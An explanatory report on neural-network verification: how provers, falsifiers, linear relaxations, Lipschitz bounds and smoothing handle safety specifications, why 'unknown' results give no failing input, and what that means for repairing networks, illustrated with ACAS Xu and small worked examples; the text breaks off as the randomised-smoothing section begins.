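# What neural-network verification can and cannot say when a network fails its safety specification, and what that means for repair

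## Networks, specifications and what it means to fail one

Neural-network verification means trying to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set, not just those tested. Most of the interest comes from uses where a wrong output can hurt people, such as aircraft control and medical diagnosis. Researchers have compared their tools in a yearly competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round's thirteen tools and 3,618 problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

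When a verification tool cannot complete a proof, it often outputs only the word "unknown". The engineer then doesn't know whether the network is faulty and has no example of a fault. How much this hampers repair depends on what has gone wrong, and people in the field use "failure" for several different events.

### A network as a function

The networks in this report are functions that take a list of numbers and return another list. They compute the output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs zero for a negative number and leaves any other number unchanged. Training sets the weights and constants. The function does not change after that, so it makes sense to prove things about it.

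Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, a survey of verification methods, use an example small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, four ReLU units and two outputs:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

The input (1, 0) makes z₁ and z₂ both 1, so z₃ is 4 and z₄ is 1, and the outputs are 4 and −9.

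### Specification, margin, counterexample, certificate

A **specification** consists of a set of allowed inputs and the outputs the network must produce on all of them. For the small network, suppose y₁ must not exceed 5 whenever both inputs lie between −1 and 1.

The **margin** is a number computed from the network's output on one input. It is zero or more when the specification holds there and negative when the network breaks it. Here the margin is 5 − y₁. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, call this number a satisfaction function, and the central formula of the subject follows directly from its definition. Write N for the network, X for the set of allowed inputs and m for the margin. Then

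N meets the specification if and only if min { m(N(x)) : x ∈ X } ≥ 0.

The specification holds exactly when the smallest margin over all allowed inputs is zero or more. This minimum is hard to find because X usually contains infinitely many points. On the small network, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have margins of 5, 1 and 3, but the input (1, −1) gives y₁ = 6 and a margin of −1. That input is a **counterexample**, an allowed input on which the network breaks the specification. One counterexample is enough to show that the specification fails, and anybody can check it by running the network.

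If the limit is raised from 5 to 7, the specification holds. The largest value y₁ takes on the allowed square is 6, so the smallest margin is 1. A proof that the specification holds is a **certificate**. A quick method that bounds each unit separately would fail to produce one. It would find that z₁ and z₂ are each at most 2, but because it ignores that they cannot both reach 2 at once, it would conclude only that y₁ is at most 8 and the margin is at least −1. That bound is correct but too weak to prove the specification, and no counterexample exists because no allowed input takes y₁ above 7. The method therefore returns a **refusal**, usually printed as "unknown", even though the network meets its specification.

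### Two running examples

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the decision logic in a lookup table of over two gigabytes, which worried them because certified avionics hardware has limited memory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a possible replacement that takes up less than three megabytes. It is an array of 45 neural networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the two aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn and a weak or strong right turn, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

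Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot rule out faults in a continuous range of inputs, so they wrote ten properties to prove. Property 1 covers encounters in which the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. In that region the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500, so the margin is 1,500 minus the score. Property 8 applies only to the network for a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left". Either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" must have the lowest score there. The margin is the lowest score among the other three advisories minus the lower of these two scores.

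The other example is the **local robustness** of an image classifier. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green changes the network's classification of a traffic light from red to green. Local robustness rules out such changes around one particular image x. The network must give x's correct label the highest score on every image within a chosen distance ε of x. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of x, so checking a network on 10,000 test images takes 10,000 separate proofs.

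### Two words with two meanings

A **verifier** is a method that tries to prove the specification for every allowed input. It is **sound** if it never certifies a network that breaks the specification, and **complete** if, given enough time, it always decides whether the specification holds. Soundness matters more, and the competition's scoring reflects this by giving ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for a refusal or a timeout, and deducting 150 for a wrong answer.

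Some verification tools, such as SobolBox, are unsound. It samples inputs, refines the most promising ones and reports that a specification holds when the sampled outputs appear to rule out a violation. Its developer describes such reports as high-confidence but unsound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) records penalties for 33 of SobolBox's answers on 100 artificial problems whose correct answers the organisers already knew.

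Papers differ in what they call "sound" and "complete". Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the words for provers, as above, while Boetius and colleagues use them for programs that search for counterexamples. Such a program is sound if the margins it reports are valid upper limits on the smallest margin, and complete if it is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists. "Sound but incomplete" therefore describes a fast prover in one paper and a **falsifier** in the other, meaning a method that looks for counterexamples and cannot prove that there are none. The prover can be trusted when it reports that the specification holds, and the falsifier when it reports a violation, so a reader who confuses the two usages will trust the wrong result. *Soundness and Completeness*, an online guide to the terminology, avoids the problem by distinguishing "sound for verification" from "sound for falsification".

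### Three events called failure

The results Katz and colleagues obtained on ACAS Xu with their verifier, Reluplex, include every kind of failure that matters here.

The network fails property 8 of its specification. Reluplex found an input on which the network's output was inconsistent with the original lookup table, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. The fault is in the network, so the right response is to change it. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain it.

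**The verifier cannot prove the specification.** Reluplex proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. It also timed out on property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. These timeouts do not show whether the networks satisfy the properties. A year later, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, a faster tool that finished checking both properties. It took about two and a half hours on property 7, where Reluplex had timed out after a day. By 2025, three tools could decide all 186 combinations of network and property in the competition's version of ACAS Xu within 116 seconds each. The specification holds in 139 of them and fails in 47.

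From those complete answers, we can work out how many of another tool's undecided cases were violations. In the same competition, the verifier NNV proved 71 of the 139 cases where the specification held and found counterexamples for 39 of the 47 where it failed. Of the 76 cases it left undecided, the specification held in 68 and the network violated it in eight. This proportion can't be assumed to apply to other tools, because NNV searches for counterexamples before it attempts a proof, which leaves fewer violations among its undecided cases.

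Verifiers have improved since the early tools, but they still leave some problems undecided because the networks have become harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six image classifiers, trained specifically to be easy to certify, on 10,000 robustness problems each. They used α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. On the worst network, it certified 60.28% of the images and left 14.33% undecided, so the network could be robust on anywhere from about 60% to about 75% of them. α,β-CROWN is meant to decide every such problem eventually, but that guarantee holds only without a time limit. The sensible response to a timeout is to allow more time or use a tighter method, perhaps with a separate search for a counterexample. Retraining would be premature, because a timeout doesn't show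 that the network violates its specification.

**The specification does not match what its author meant.** Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex reported violations on 35 of the 36 networks tested, though two of these were rounding errors in the tool. Katz and colleagues explain that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, and all 36 were for situations in which that advisory was something other than "clear of conflict". Most of the counterexamples were real, but the property needed correcting.

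This kind of failure is uncomfortable because revising a requirement after the network has violated it can be either a legitimate correction or an excuse. A verifier can't determine which it is; that takes someone who knows what the aircraft should do. The competition still scores property 2 on all 45 networks, which is reasonable because a property can be used to compare tools as long as it is clearly defined, even if it is a poor requirement.

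A specification can also be too weak, and this mistake is harder to notice because the proof succeeds. Katz and colleagues define local robustness slightly differently from Kwiatkowska and Zhang: the network must give every input near x the same label as x, whether or not that label is correct. A classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign throughout the neighbourhood therefore passes. Someone must also choose the size of the neighbourhood, and the result can depend on that choice. Around one ACAS Xu input, Katz and colleagues proved robustness for changes of up to 0.025 but found a counterexample within 0.05.

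### The argument under test

Of these events, the refusal is the awkward one for anybody who wants to fix a network. A real violation comes with an input to work on, at least if a falsifier or a suitable verifier has found it, and a bad specification can be rewritten by its author. A refusal seems to offer nothing to work on. The argument for that pessimistic view has four steps:

1. Many verification methods can only prove. They can return a certificate, but they have no means of returning a counterexample.
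2. A missing proof is compatible with a safe network, as it was in 68 of NNV's 76 undecided cases.
3. So a refusal from such a method hands over no failing input.
4. Targeted repair, which means changing a trained network to remove a specific violation while leaving its other behaviour as it was, normally starts from a failing input.

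## Finding one failing input and proving there is none

Evidence that a network is faulty is much easier to check than evidence that it is safe. On the small example network, a single run on (1, −1) shows that a limit of 5 on y₁ fails, but no number of runs can show that a limit of 7 holds.

A proof has to cover whole regions of inputs at a time. On the small network we can do this by hand. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and its maximum is easy to compute. We only need to consider both cases for z₁ and z₂, since the input to z₃ is never negative and z₄ has no effect on y₁.

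| z₁ | z₂ | y₁ | Largest value of y₁ on the allowed square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on | on | 4x₁ − 2x₂ | 6, at (1, −1) |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | 3x₁ − 3x₂ | 6, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The four rows together prove that the limit of 7 holds, while the first row alone shows that the limit of 5 fails. This difference in effort grows quickly, because each extra ReLU can double the number of rows. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, although most of them do not occur for any input.

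### Why a violation always has a short proof

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a violation is **NP-complete**. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

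Katz and colleagues stated this result when they introduced Reluplex, but their proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2021) fixed both halves of the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

For the first half, the short proof, Katz and colleagues used the failing input itself. But a real number can have any number of digits, and they gave no argument that a network with a violation always has a failing input that is short to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off state of each ReLU, which takes one bit per unit. Given those bits, the problem becomes a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear constraints), which computers can solve in polynomial time. If the smallest margin is negative, the violation is proved. This is the same calculation as one row of the table above.

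The second half shows that the problem is hard, by translating logic puzzles into networks. In such a puzzle, known as 3-SAT, you get a list of clauses like "A or B or not C" and have to make all of them true at once. Each variable becomes an input to the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and small groups of ReLUs compute the clauses. But a network accepts any real number, so it also needs a part that detects values between 0 and 1. The detector in the original proof accepted all of them. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

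max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. (Katz and colleagues also fixed this half, in a slightly different way, in a later version of their paper.) The resulting network has an input that produces the target output exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding violations would solve every such puzzle fast.

The problem stays hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four units wide.

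Nobody knows of a comparable short proof for the *absence* of a violation. If every safe network had one, every problem in NP would also have short proofs for its "no" answers, which most complexity theorists doubt. Showing that some safe networks have no short proof would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open question. AI systems proved a related statement about algebraic computation, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade thinks P versus NP still needs new methods.

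### What follows in practice

NP-completeness describes only the worst case, and many safe networks have short proofs of safety. For example, if the limit on the small network were 9, the crude unit-by-unit bound of 8 would be enough to prove the specification in a few lines of arithmetic.

The number of ReLUs drives the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time once that number is bounded. A unit that stays on (or stays off) over all the allowed inputs adds no cases to a proof. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of problems in the 2025 verification competition whose designers rewrote existing networks to compute the same function with fewer of these stable units, which made the same specifications harder to verify. So two networks with identical behaviour can differ a lot in how hard they are to certify.

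Checking a failing input is quick, but finding one is the NP-complete problem in the theorem. A search can therefore fail because the problem is too hard for the method, just as a proof can. Rounding also makes the check slightly unreliable. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the specification on one machine and satisfied it on another.

### How a falsifier searches

The standard method is **projected gradient descent**, or PGD. It treats the search as an attempt to push the margin below zero:

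1. Pick a random allowed input.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin, which tells you for each input number whether raising it would raise or lower the margin. The calculation is the one that training uses, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.
3. Move each input number a fixed step in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. If a number has left its allowed range, put it back at the nearest allowed value. This is the "projection".
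5. Run the network. If the margin is negative, report the input. Otherwise go back to step 2, and after a set number of rounds start again from a new random input.

On the small network with a limit of 5 and a step of 0.5, a search starts at (0.5, 0.2), where the margin is 3.4. The first step moves it to (1, −0.3), where the margin is 0.4. The second moves it to (1, −0.8), which is a counterexample because the margin is −0.6.

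A gradient search that starts at (−0.5, 0.2) never moves. Both z₁ and z₂ are off there, so small changes to the input don't affect y₁ and the gradient is zero. The same is true in a quarter of the allowed square. Restarting from other points addresses this problem, and serious attacks restart many times.

The alternative is to sample inputs at random, which needs no gradient and works on any system you can run. Its success depends on how much of the allowed set fails. With a limit of 5, about 1.7% of the square violates the specification, and 100 random samples would miss that region about 17% of the time. With a limit of 5.9, the network still fails at (1, −1), but the failing region shrinks to one part in 5,760 of the square, and 100 samples miss it 98% of the time. PGD from (0.5, 0.2) needs only one more step than it did with the limit of 5. The gap between the two methods grows with the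 number of input dimensions, because a region that is narrow in every direction takes up a vanishing share of a high-dimensional space.

One advantage of random sampling is that a search that finds no failures still limits how common they can be. If a share p of inputs fails, n independent samples all miss the failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So after n samples without a failure, you can say with 95% confidence that p is below roughly 3/n. But the specification requires p to be zero, which the samples can't establish.

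A failed gradient search supports even less. A thousand unsuccessful restarts suggest that fewer than about 0.3% of starting points lead this particular attack to a violation, but they don't measure how many violations the network has.

### Learned adversaries for rare failures

Gradients are little help when a test's only possible outcomes are a crash or no crash. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied this case at DeepMind in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, using agents trained by trial and error in simulators. One kind of agent drove a car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random initial pose and failed if the body fell.

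They started from how many trials random testing needs. To be reasonably confident that a failure rate is below ε, you need at least 1/ε trials. If a carmaker thinks one accident outweighs 100 million miles of good driving, it has to drive about 100 million test miles before it has useful evidence.

Uesato and colleagues trained a model to predict which situations were dangerous so that they could test those first. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide training data. A typical humanoid agent, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, fell once in 110,000 episodes. The researchers therefore used failures recorded during training, from earlier, clumsier versions of the same agent. Their model estimated the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. The search drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest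 predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

| | Random testing | Learned adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving: episodes to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: time | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid: episodes to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: time | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

These are medians over five agents per task. The times exclude the predictor's training, which took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid.

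I find another comparison more telling than the speed-up. Of 50 humanoid agents from different points in training, 36 never failed under random testing.

The tester would have had no reason to prefer any of the 36 agents. The learned adversary did find failures in the weaker agents, and the agent chosen using its results was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on finished agents failing in roughly the same ways as their earlier versions. They also tried a simpler method, rerunning the exact starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For one humanoid agent, none of those failures recurred, although the agent still had others. A learned predictor generalises better than a list of old cases, but it could also miss a new kind of failure.

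### Networks built to hide a violation

To measure how often a search misses violations, you need networks with violations you already know about. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built such networks in *SoundnessBench*, mainly to catch verifiers that certify faulty networks. These verifiers are difficult to catch on hard problems, because if one tool reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample, nobody knows whether the proof is right.

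They trained 26 small image-style classifiers on random data, each with 10 to 75 input numbers and two classes. For each network they chose ten inputs and planted one counterexample near each, close to a corner of the allowed neighbourhood. They trained the network to meet two conflicting goals, giving the wrong label at each planted point and the right label at every point that a PGD attack could find.

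Two details made this work. Zhou and colleagues made the network only slightly wrong at the planted point, since a large error there would create a slope for the attack to follow. They also trained against attack points from the last 300 rounds as well as the newest ones. When they trained against only the newest points, which is ordinary adversarial training, they got no hidden counterexamples.

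They then attacked the finished networks much harder, with PGD (1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each) and a second suite of attacks, AutoAttack. All 260 planted points were real violations, but the attacks found no counterexample in 206 (79%) of the 260 neighbourhoods. On the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the neighbourhoods extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction, and the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input.

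The 79% comes from networks designed to defeat attacks, so it doesn't estimate how often attacks miss violations in ordinary networks. Ordinary adversarial training didn't hide any violations, which is mildly reassuring. Still, the result shows that a strong attack's failure to find a violation doesn't prove there is none. It also gives a specific reason for caution when developers test a network with the same attack they trained it against.

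The benchmark also caught three established verifiers certifying networks that had a planted violation:

- α,β-CROWN wrongly certified seven or all ten of the problems that remained on two of the networks with average-pooling layers, depending on its settings.
- NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, wrongly certified four or all ten of the same problems, again depending on its settings.
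- The 2023 version of Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, wrongly certified 29 of 30 problems on one network with tanh units and two vision transformers.

The first two errors had the same cause. Both tools use a software library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that a pooling layer's windows always move by exactly their own width. Its developers have since fixed this. Nobody has identified the cause of Marabou's errors. These verifiers are sound in theory, but their software can still have bugs. Because two verifiers can share the same faulty code, their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

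The 2025 competition included a later set of 50 such problems, again with a violation in every one. α,β-CROWN found all 50 violations, while NeuralSAT wrongly certified 12 of the problems and the verifier CORA wrongly certified 18.

### When "none found" becomes "none exists"

SobolBox, the unsound sampling tool described earlier, reports that the specification holds when its search finds no failing input. It picks its samples with a Sobol sequence, which spreads them evenly over the allowed inputs.

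Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 wrong answers from SobolBox under their strict rule, under which a counterexample is valid only if it breaks the specification when they rerun it. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth for rounding, the count rose to 437, because more of the other tools' counterexamples then counted as valid and contradicted SobolBox's answers. Both counts include any invalid counterexamples from SobolBox itself, but almost all of the increase came from its false reports that a specification holds.

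The errors were spread very unevenly. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, SobolBox found 43 of the 47 violations, and at most one of its roughly 120 reports that the property holds was wrong. On safeNLP, a set of 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, it found 215 of 647 violations, and nearly half of its about 800 reports that the specification holds were wrong under the tolerant rule.

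The safeNLP figures show roughly how much a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a violation. An engineer who knew only the overall totals would have put the chance of a violation in any one problem at 60% before running SobolBox, and still at nearly 50% after SobolBox reported none. The number of inputs probably explains part of the difference from ACAS Xu. Another likely reason is that the safeNLP networks were adversarially trained with PGD, which removes the violations that are easiest to find.

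## How a certifying method works and why its refusal names no failing input

A certifying method computes a range of values that each unit could take across all allowed inputs, carries those ranges through to the output, and checks whether the margin could drop below zero. If it could not, the network is certified for that set of inputs. If it could, the check shows only that the ranges are too wide to rule out a violation. The method has no failing input to report because it never runs the network on a particular input.

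Some of these methods produce a candidate input in the process. This is the input where the approximation is at its worst, and the network may behave correctly there.

### Interval propagation

The simplest certifying method is **interval propagation**, often abbreviated IBP (interval bound propagation). Suppose the numbers v entering a layer lie between l and u, and the layer computes Wv + b. Write c = (l + u)/2 for the midpoints and r = (u − l)/2 for the half-widths. The layer's outputs then lie between

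Wc + b − |W|r and Wc + b + |W|r,

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications, so bounding a network over infinitely many inputs costs about as much as running it twice.

Sometimes these bounds are enough for a proof. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark for networks trained to be certifiable, gives the example 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2. The final output therefore also lies between 0 and 2, which proves it is never negative.

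Interval propagation loses precision because a range does not record which input produced which value. This is the quick method that failed to certify the two-input network at the start of this report, and the lost precision is why it could only show that y₁ is at most 8, instead of at most 6. In deeper networks, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, and Mao and colleagues note that the error grows exponentially with depth.

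### Drawing straight lines around a ReLU

A **linear relaxation** keeps track of how each unit depends on the layer before it. If a ReLU's input range lies entirely on one side of zero, the unit is linear there and needs no approximation. The trouble comes from units whose range runs from a negative l to a positive u. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, set out the standard ways of handling them. The tightest replaces the equation y = ReLU(v) with three inequalities:

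y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, and y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

On a graph, these lines enclose a triangle whose two lower edges are the real ReLU, so this is called the **triangle relaxation**. The triangle is tallest at v = 0, where the real unit outputs 0 but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to −lu/(u − l). If v ranges from −1 to 1, that upper limit is 0.5.

Every constraint is now linear, so a linear program can find the smallest margin that the relaxed network allows. On the two-input network, the upper lines for z₁ and z₂ combine to give y₁ ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ + 4, which is at most 7 on the allowed square. The triangle relaxation therefore certifies the limit of 7, which intervals could not. It would not certify a limit of 6.5, although the network meets that limit too.

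Linear programs are slow on large networks. A cheaper version keeps the upper line but only one lower line, y ≥ λv, usually with a slope λ of 0 or 1. Two groups published this method under different names, CROWN in 2018 and DeepPoly in 2019, and Baader and colleagues describe the two as mathematically identical. The calculation runs backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer's units.
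2. Replace each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is a linear function of the previous layer that never exceeds the margin.
3. Repeat until only the network's inputs are left.
4. Set each input to whichever end of its range makes the function smallest. The value there is the bound.

A refinement called α-CROWN allows any slope between 0 and 1 and tunes the slopes to raise the bound. The competition winner α,β-CROWN combines this tuning with splitting the problem into cases, as Kaulen and colleagues describe.

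### Two networks with the same bound

Two tiny networks illustrate what information a refusal lacks. Each takes one input x between −1 and 1 and must output at least 0, so its margin equals its output.

- Network A: ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.8
- Network B: ReLU(x + 1) − 0.3

Network A is safe. On the allowed range, ReLU(x + 1) equals x + 1, and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x. The x terms cancel, so the output is 0.2 everywhere on that range.

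Network B is faulty because its output, x + 0.7, is negative for every x below −0.7 and reaches −0.3 at x = −1.

Interval propagation gives network A a bound of 0 − 1 + 0 − 0.8 = −1.8. Reaching that value would require ReLU(x + 1) to be 0, which happens only at x = −1, and ReLU(x) to be 1, which happens only at x = 1, so no input produces it.

The triangle relaxation does better. ReLU(x + 1) needs no approximation. ReLU(x) has a minus sign in front of it, so the worst case puts it on its upper line, (x + 1)/2. ReLU(−x) has a plus sign, so the worst case puts it on its lower edge, which is the true ReLU. The relaxed output is

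(x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + ReLU(−x) − 0.8 = (x + 1)/2 + ReLU(−x) − 0.8.

This is smallest at x = 0, where it equals −0.3. The relaxation gets there by letting ReLU(0) be 0.5.

CROWN also needs a slope λ for ReLU(−x), and the relaxed output is then −0.3 + (½ − λ)x. The table shows the effect of each choice of λ.

| Method | Bound for A | Input where the relaxation of A reaches it | Bound for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
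| Intervals | −1.8 | none | −0.3 |
| CROWN, slope 0 | −0.8 | x = −1 | −0.3 |
| CROWN, slope 1 | −0.8 | x = 1 | −0.3 |
| CROWN, slope ½ | −0.3 | every x | −0.3 |
| Triangle | −0.3 | x = 0 | −0.3 |
| True smallest margin | 0.2 | every x | −0.3 |

The triangle relaxation and a well-tuned CROWN each give the safe network and the faulty one exactly the same bound. The user therefore can't tell the two networks apart from the verifier's output, even if it includes the bound as well as "unknown". Cruder methods are misleading here because they give the safe network the worse bound.

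### What a negative bound leaves open

The reason is a one-way inequality. A relaxation allows everything the network can do and more, so its smallest margin can't be higher than the network's:

bound ≤ true smallest margin.

If the lower bound on the margin is zero or more, the true margin must be too, and the specification holds. If the lower bound is −0.3, the true margin could be −0.3 or anything higher, so the specification may or may not hold.

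The network may behave correctly at the relaxation's worst point. At x = 0, network A's relaxation gives −0.3 but the network itself gives 0.2, so the violation is a **spurious counterexample**. CROWN's worst point for the same network jumps from one end of the range to the other when the slope changes, even though the network stays the same. The worst point's location depends on where the approximation is loose as well as on where the network is weak.

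The triangle's worst point is sometimes also the network's. On the two-input network it is (1, −1), which is where y₁ is largest. If the limit is 5, this point is a genuine counterexample. If the limit is 6.5, the triangle still refuses and has the same worst point, but the network is safe there. Telling these cases apart requires running the network on the point, which a method that only certifies doesn't do.

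Larger networks can have the same problem as Network A. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built 225 test problems that they had proved safe by hand. One family uses pairs of ReLUs that share an input s, in the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) with b larger than c. The difference can never be negative, because a ReLU never decreases as its input grows. But if s runs from −2 to 2, with b = 1 and c = 0, the triangle relaxation puts the difference as low as −0.5, because it treats the two units as independent even though they share an input. These errors accumulate in a network that adds up many such pairs.

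Troxell and colleagues gave five leading verifiers ten minutes for each problem. All five can split a problem into cases, so they don't rely on a relaxation alone. On the 46 problems with paired ReLUs, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT did best, proving 36 each, and nnenum did worst, proving 31. Over the whole set, α,β-CROWN got 193 of 225 right. The problems were meant to be hard, so these aren't typical success rates. But they show that even the best available tools can fail to prove that a safe network is safe, and here we know the networks are safe without relying on another verifier.

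In the same experiment, several verifiers made the opposite error and reported violations where there were none, mostly because of rounding. This happened, for example, when the neighbourhood reached 99.9% of the way to the nearest real violation.

### The limit on treating units one at a time

A better solver cannot remove these refusals for any method that approximates each unit separately. The triangle is already the smallest convex region (one with no dents or holes) that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, so any other convex approximation of a single unit must contain the triangle. Solving the triangle's linear program exactly therefore gives the best bound that such a method can reach. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

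Rewriting the network doesn't always help either. It works for network A, because a network that outputs the constant 0.2 computes the same function without ReLUs. The larger of two numbers, max(x, y), is harder. A network can compute it as y + ReLU(x − y), and with both inputs between 0 and 1, its true maximum is 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), so a verifier using it could not certify a limit of 1.2, although the limit holds. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) in a form for which the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds on every box of inputs.

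The result is surprising because the function is so easy to maximize. It never decreases when either input grows, so its maximum over a box is always at the top corner, and one evaluation finds it. The theorem covers even increasing, convex functions like this one once they have more than one input. With a single input, however, every convex piecewise linear function has some network that the triangle relaxation can bound exactly.

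One way past the barrier is to approximate several units together. On network A, a joint treatment of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) would include the fact that their difference is x, and the bound would rise to the true value of 0.2. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that these multi-neuron relaxations are still incomplete for general ReLU networks, even if they treat all the units in each layer jointly and as tightly as possible. But any function that a ReLU network can compute can be rewritten as a network that a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. This is not true of single-unit methods.

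A refusal may therefore come from how someone wrote the network down, as with network A, or from a limit of the whole family of methods, as with max(x, y). Neither cause involves a fault in the network. University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024) accordingly lists intervals and DeepPoly as incomplete, and solvers that work through the on/off cases as complete.

### Lipschitz bounds

Another way to certify a network is to limit how fast its output can change. A **Lipschitz constant** for the margin is a number L such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the margin by more than L × d. If the margin is m₀ at the centre of a neighbourhood of radius ε, then everywhere in the neighbourhood it is at least

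m₀ − Lε.

Given L, a single run of the network produces the certificate, but finding a small enough L is difficult. The smallest valid L is hard to compute, so a common shortcut is to find the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch a difference and multiply these factors together.

For network A, none of the three hidden units can change faster than x, and their effects on the output might all add up, so the shortcut gives L = 3. The true constant is 0 because the output never changes. The margin at the centre, x = 0, is 0.2, so the bound is 0.2 − 3 = −2.8. For network B, the shortcut gives L = 1, which is correct, and the bound is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The method certifies neither network, and again the safe one, A, gets the lower bound.

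This kind of refusal gives even less information than CROWN's. L limits how fast the output can change but doesn't specify a direction, so the calculation gives no worst point to test. It shows only that, if the output changed at that rate, the margin could reach zero before the edge of the neighbourhood.

Lipschitz certificates work much better on networks built for them. One family in Troxell and colleagues' test set consists of convolutional networks in which every layer shrinks differences by at least a fixed factor. If each of ten layers at least halves them, a change at the input shrinks to less than a thousandth of its size at the output. All five verifiers certified all 50 networks in this family.

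SortNet is an image classifier whose design guarantees L = 1 for every class score when distance means the largest change to any one input number. No score can then move by more than ε, so if the top score leads by more than 2ε, no allowed change can alter the label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares SortNet with ReLU networks trained for certification on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When each colour value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255, SortNet was certifiably correct on 40.39% of test images and the best ReLU network on 35.84%. When the limit was 2 steps, SortNet's share was lower, at 56.94% against 65.08%.

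### Randomised smoothing and its abstentions

**Randomised smoothing** certifies a different object. Instead of the network itself, it considers a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and gives the most common label. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a typical set-up on CIFAR-10, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25 on every colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1):

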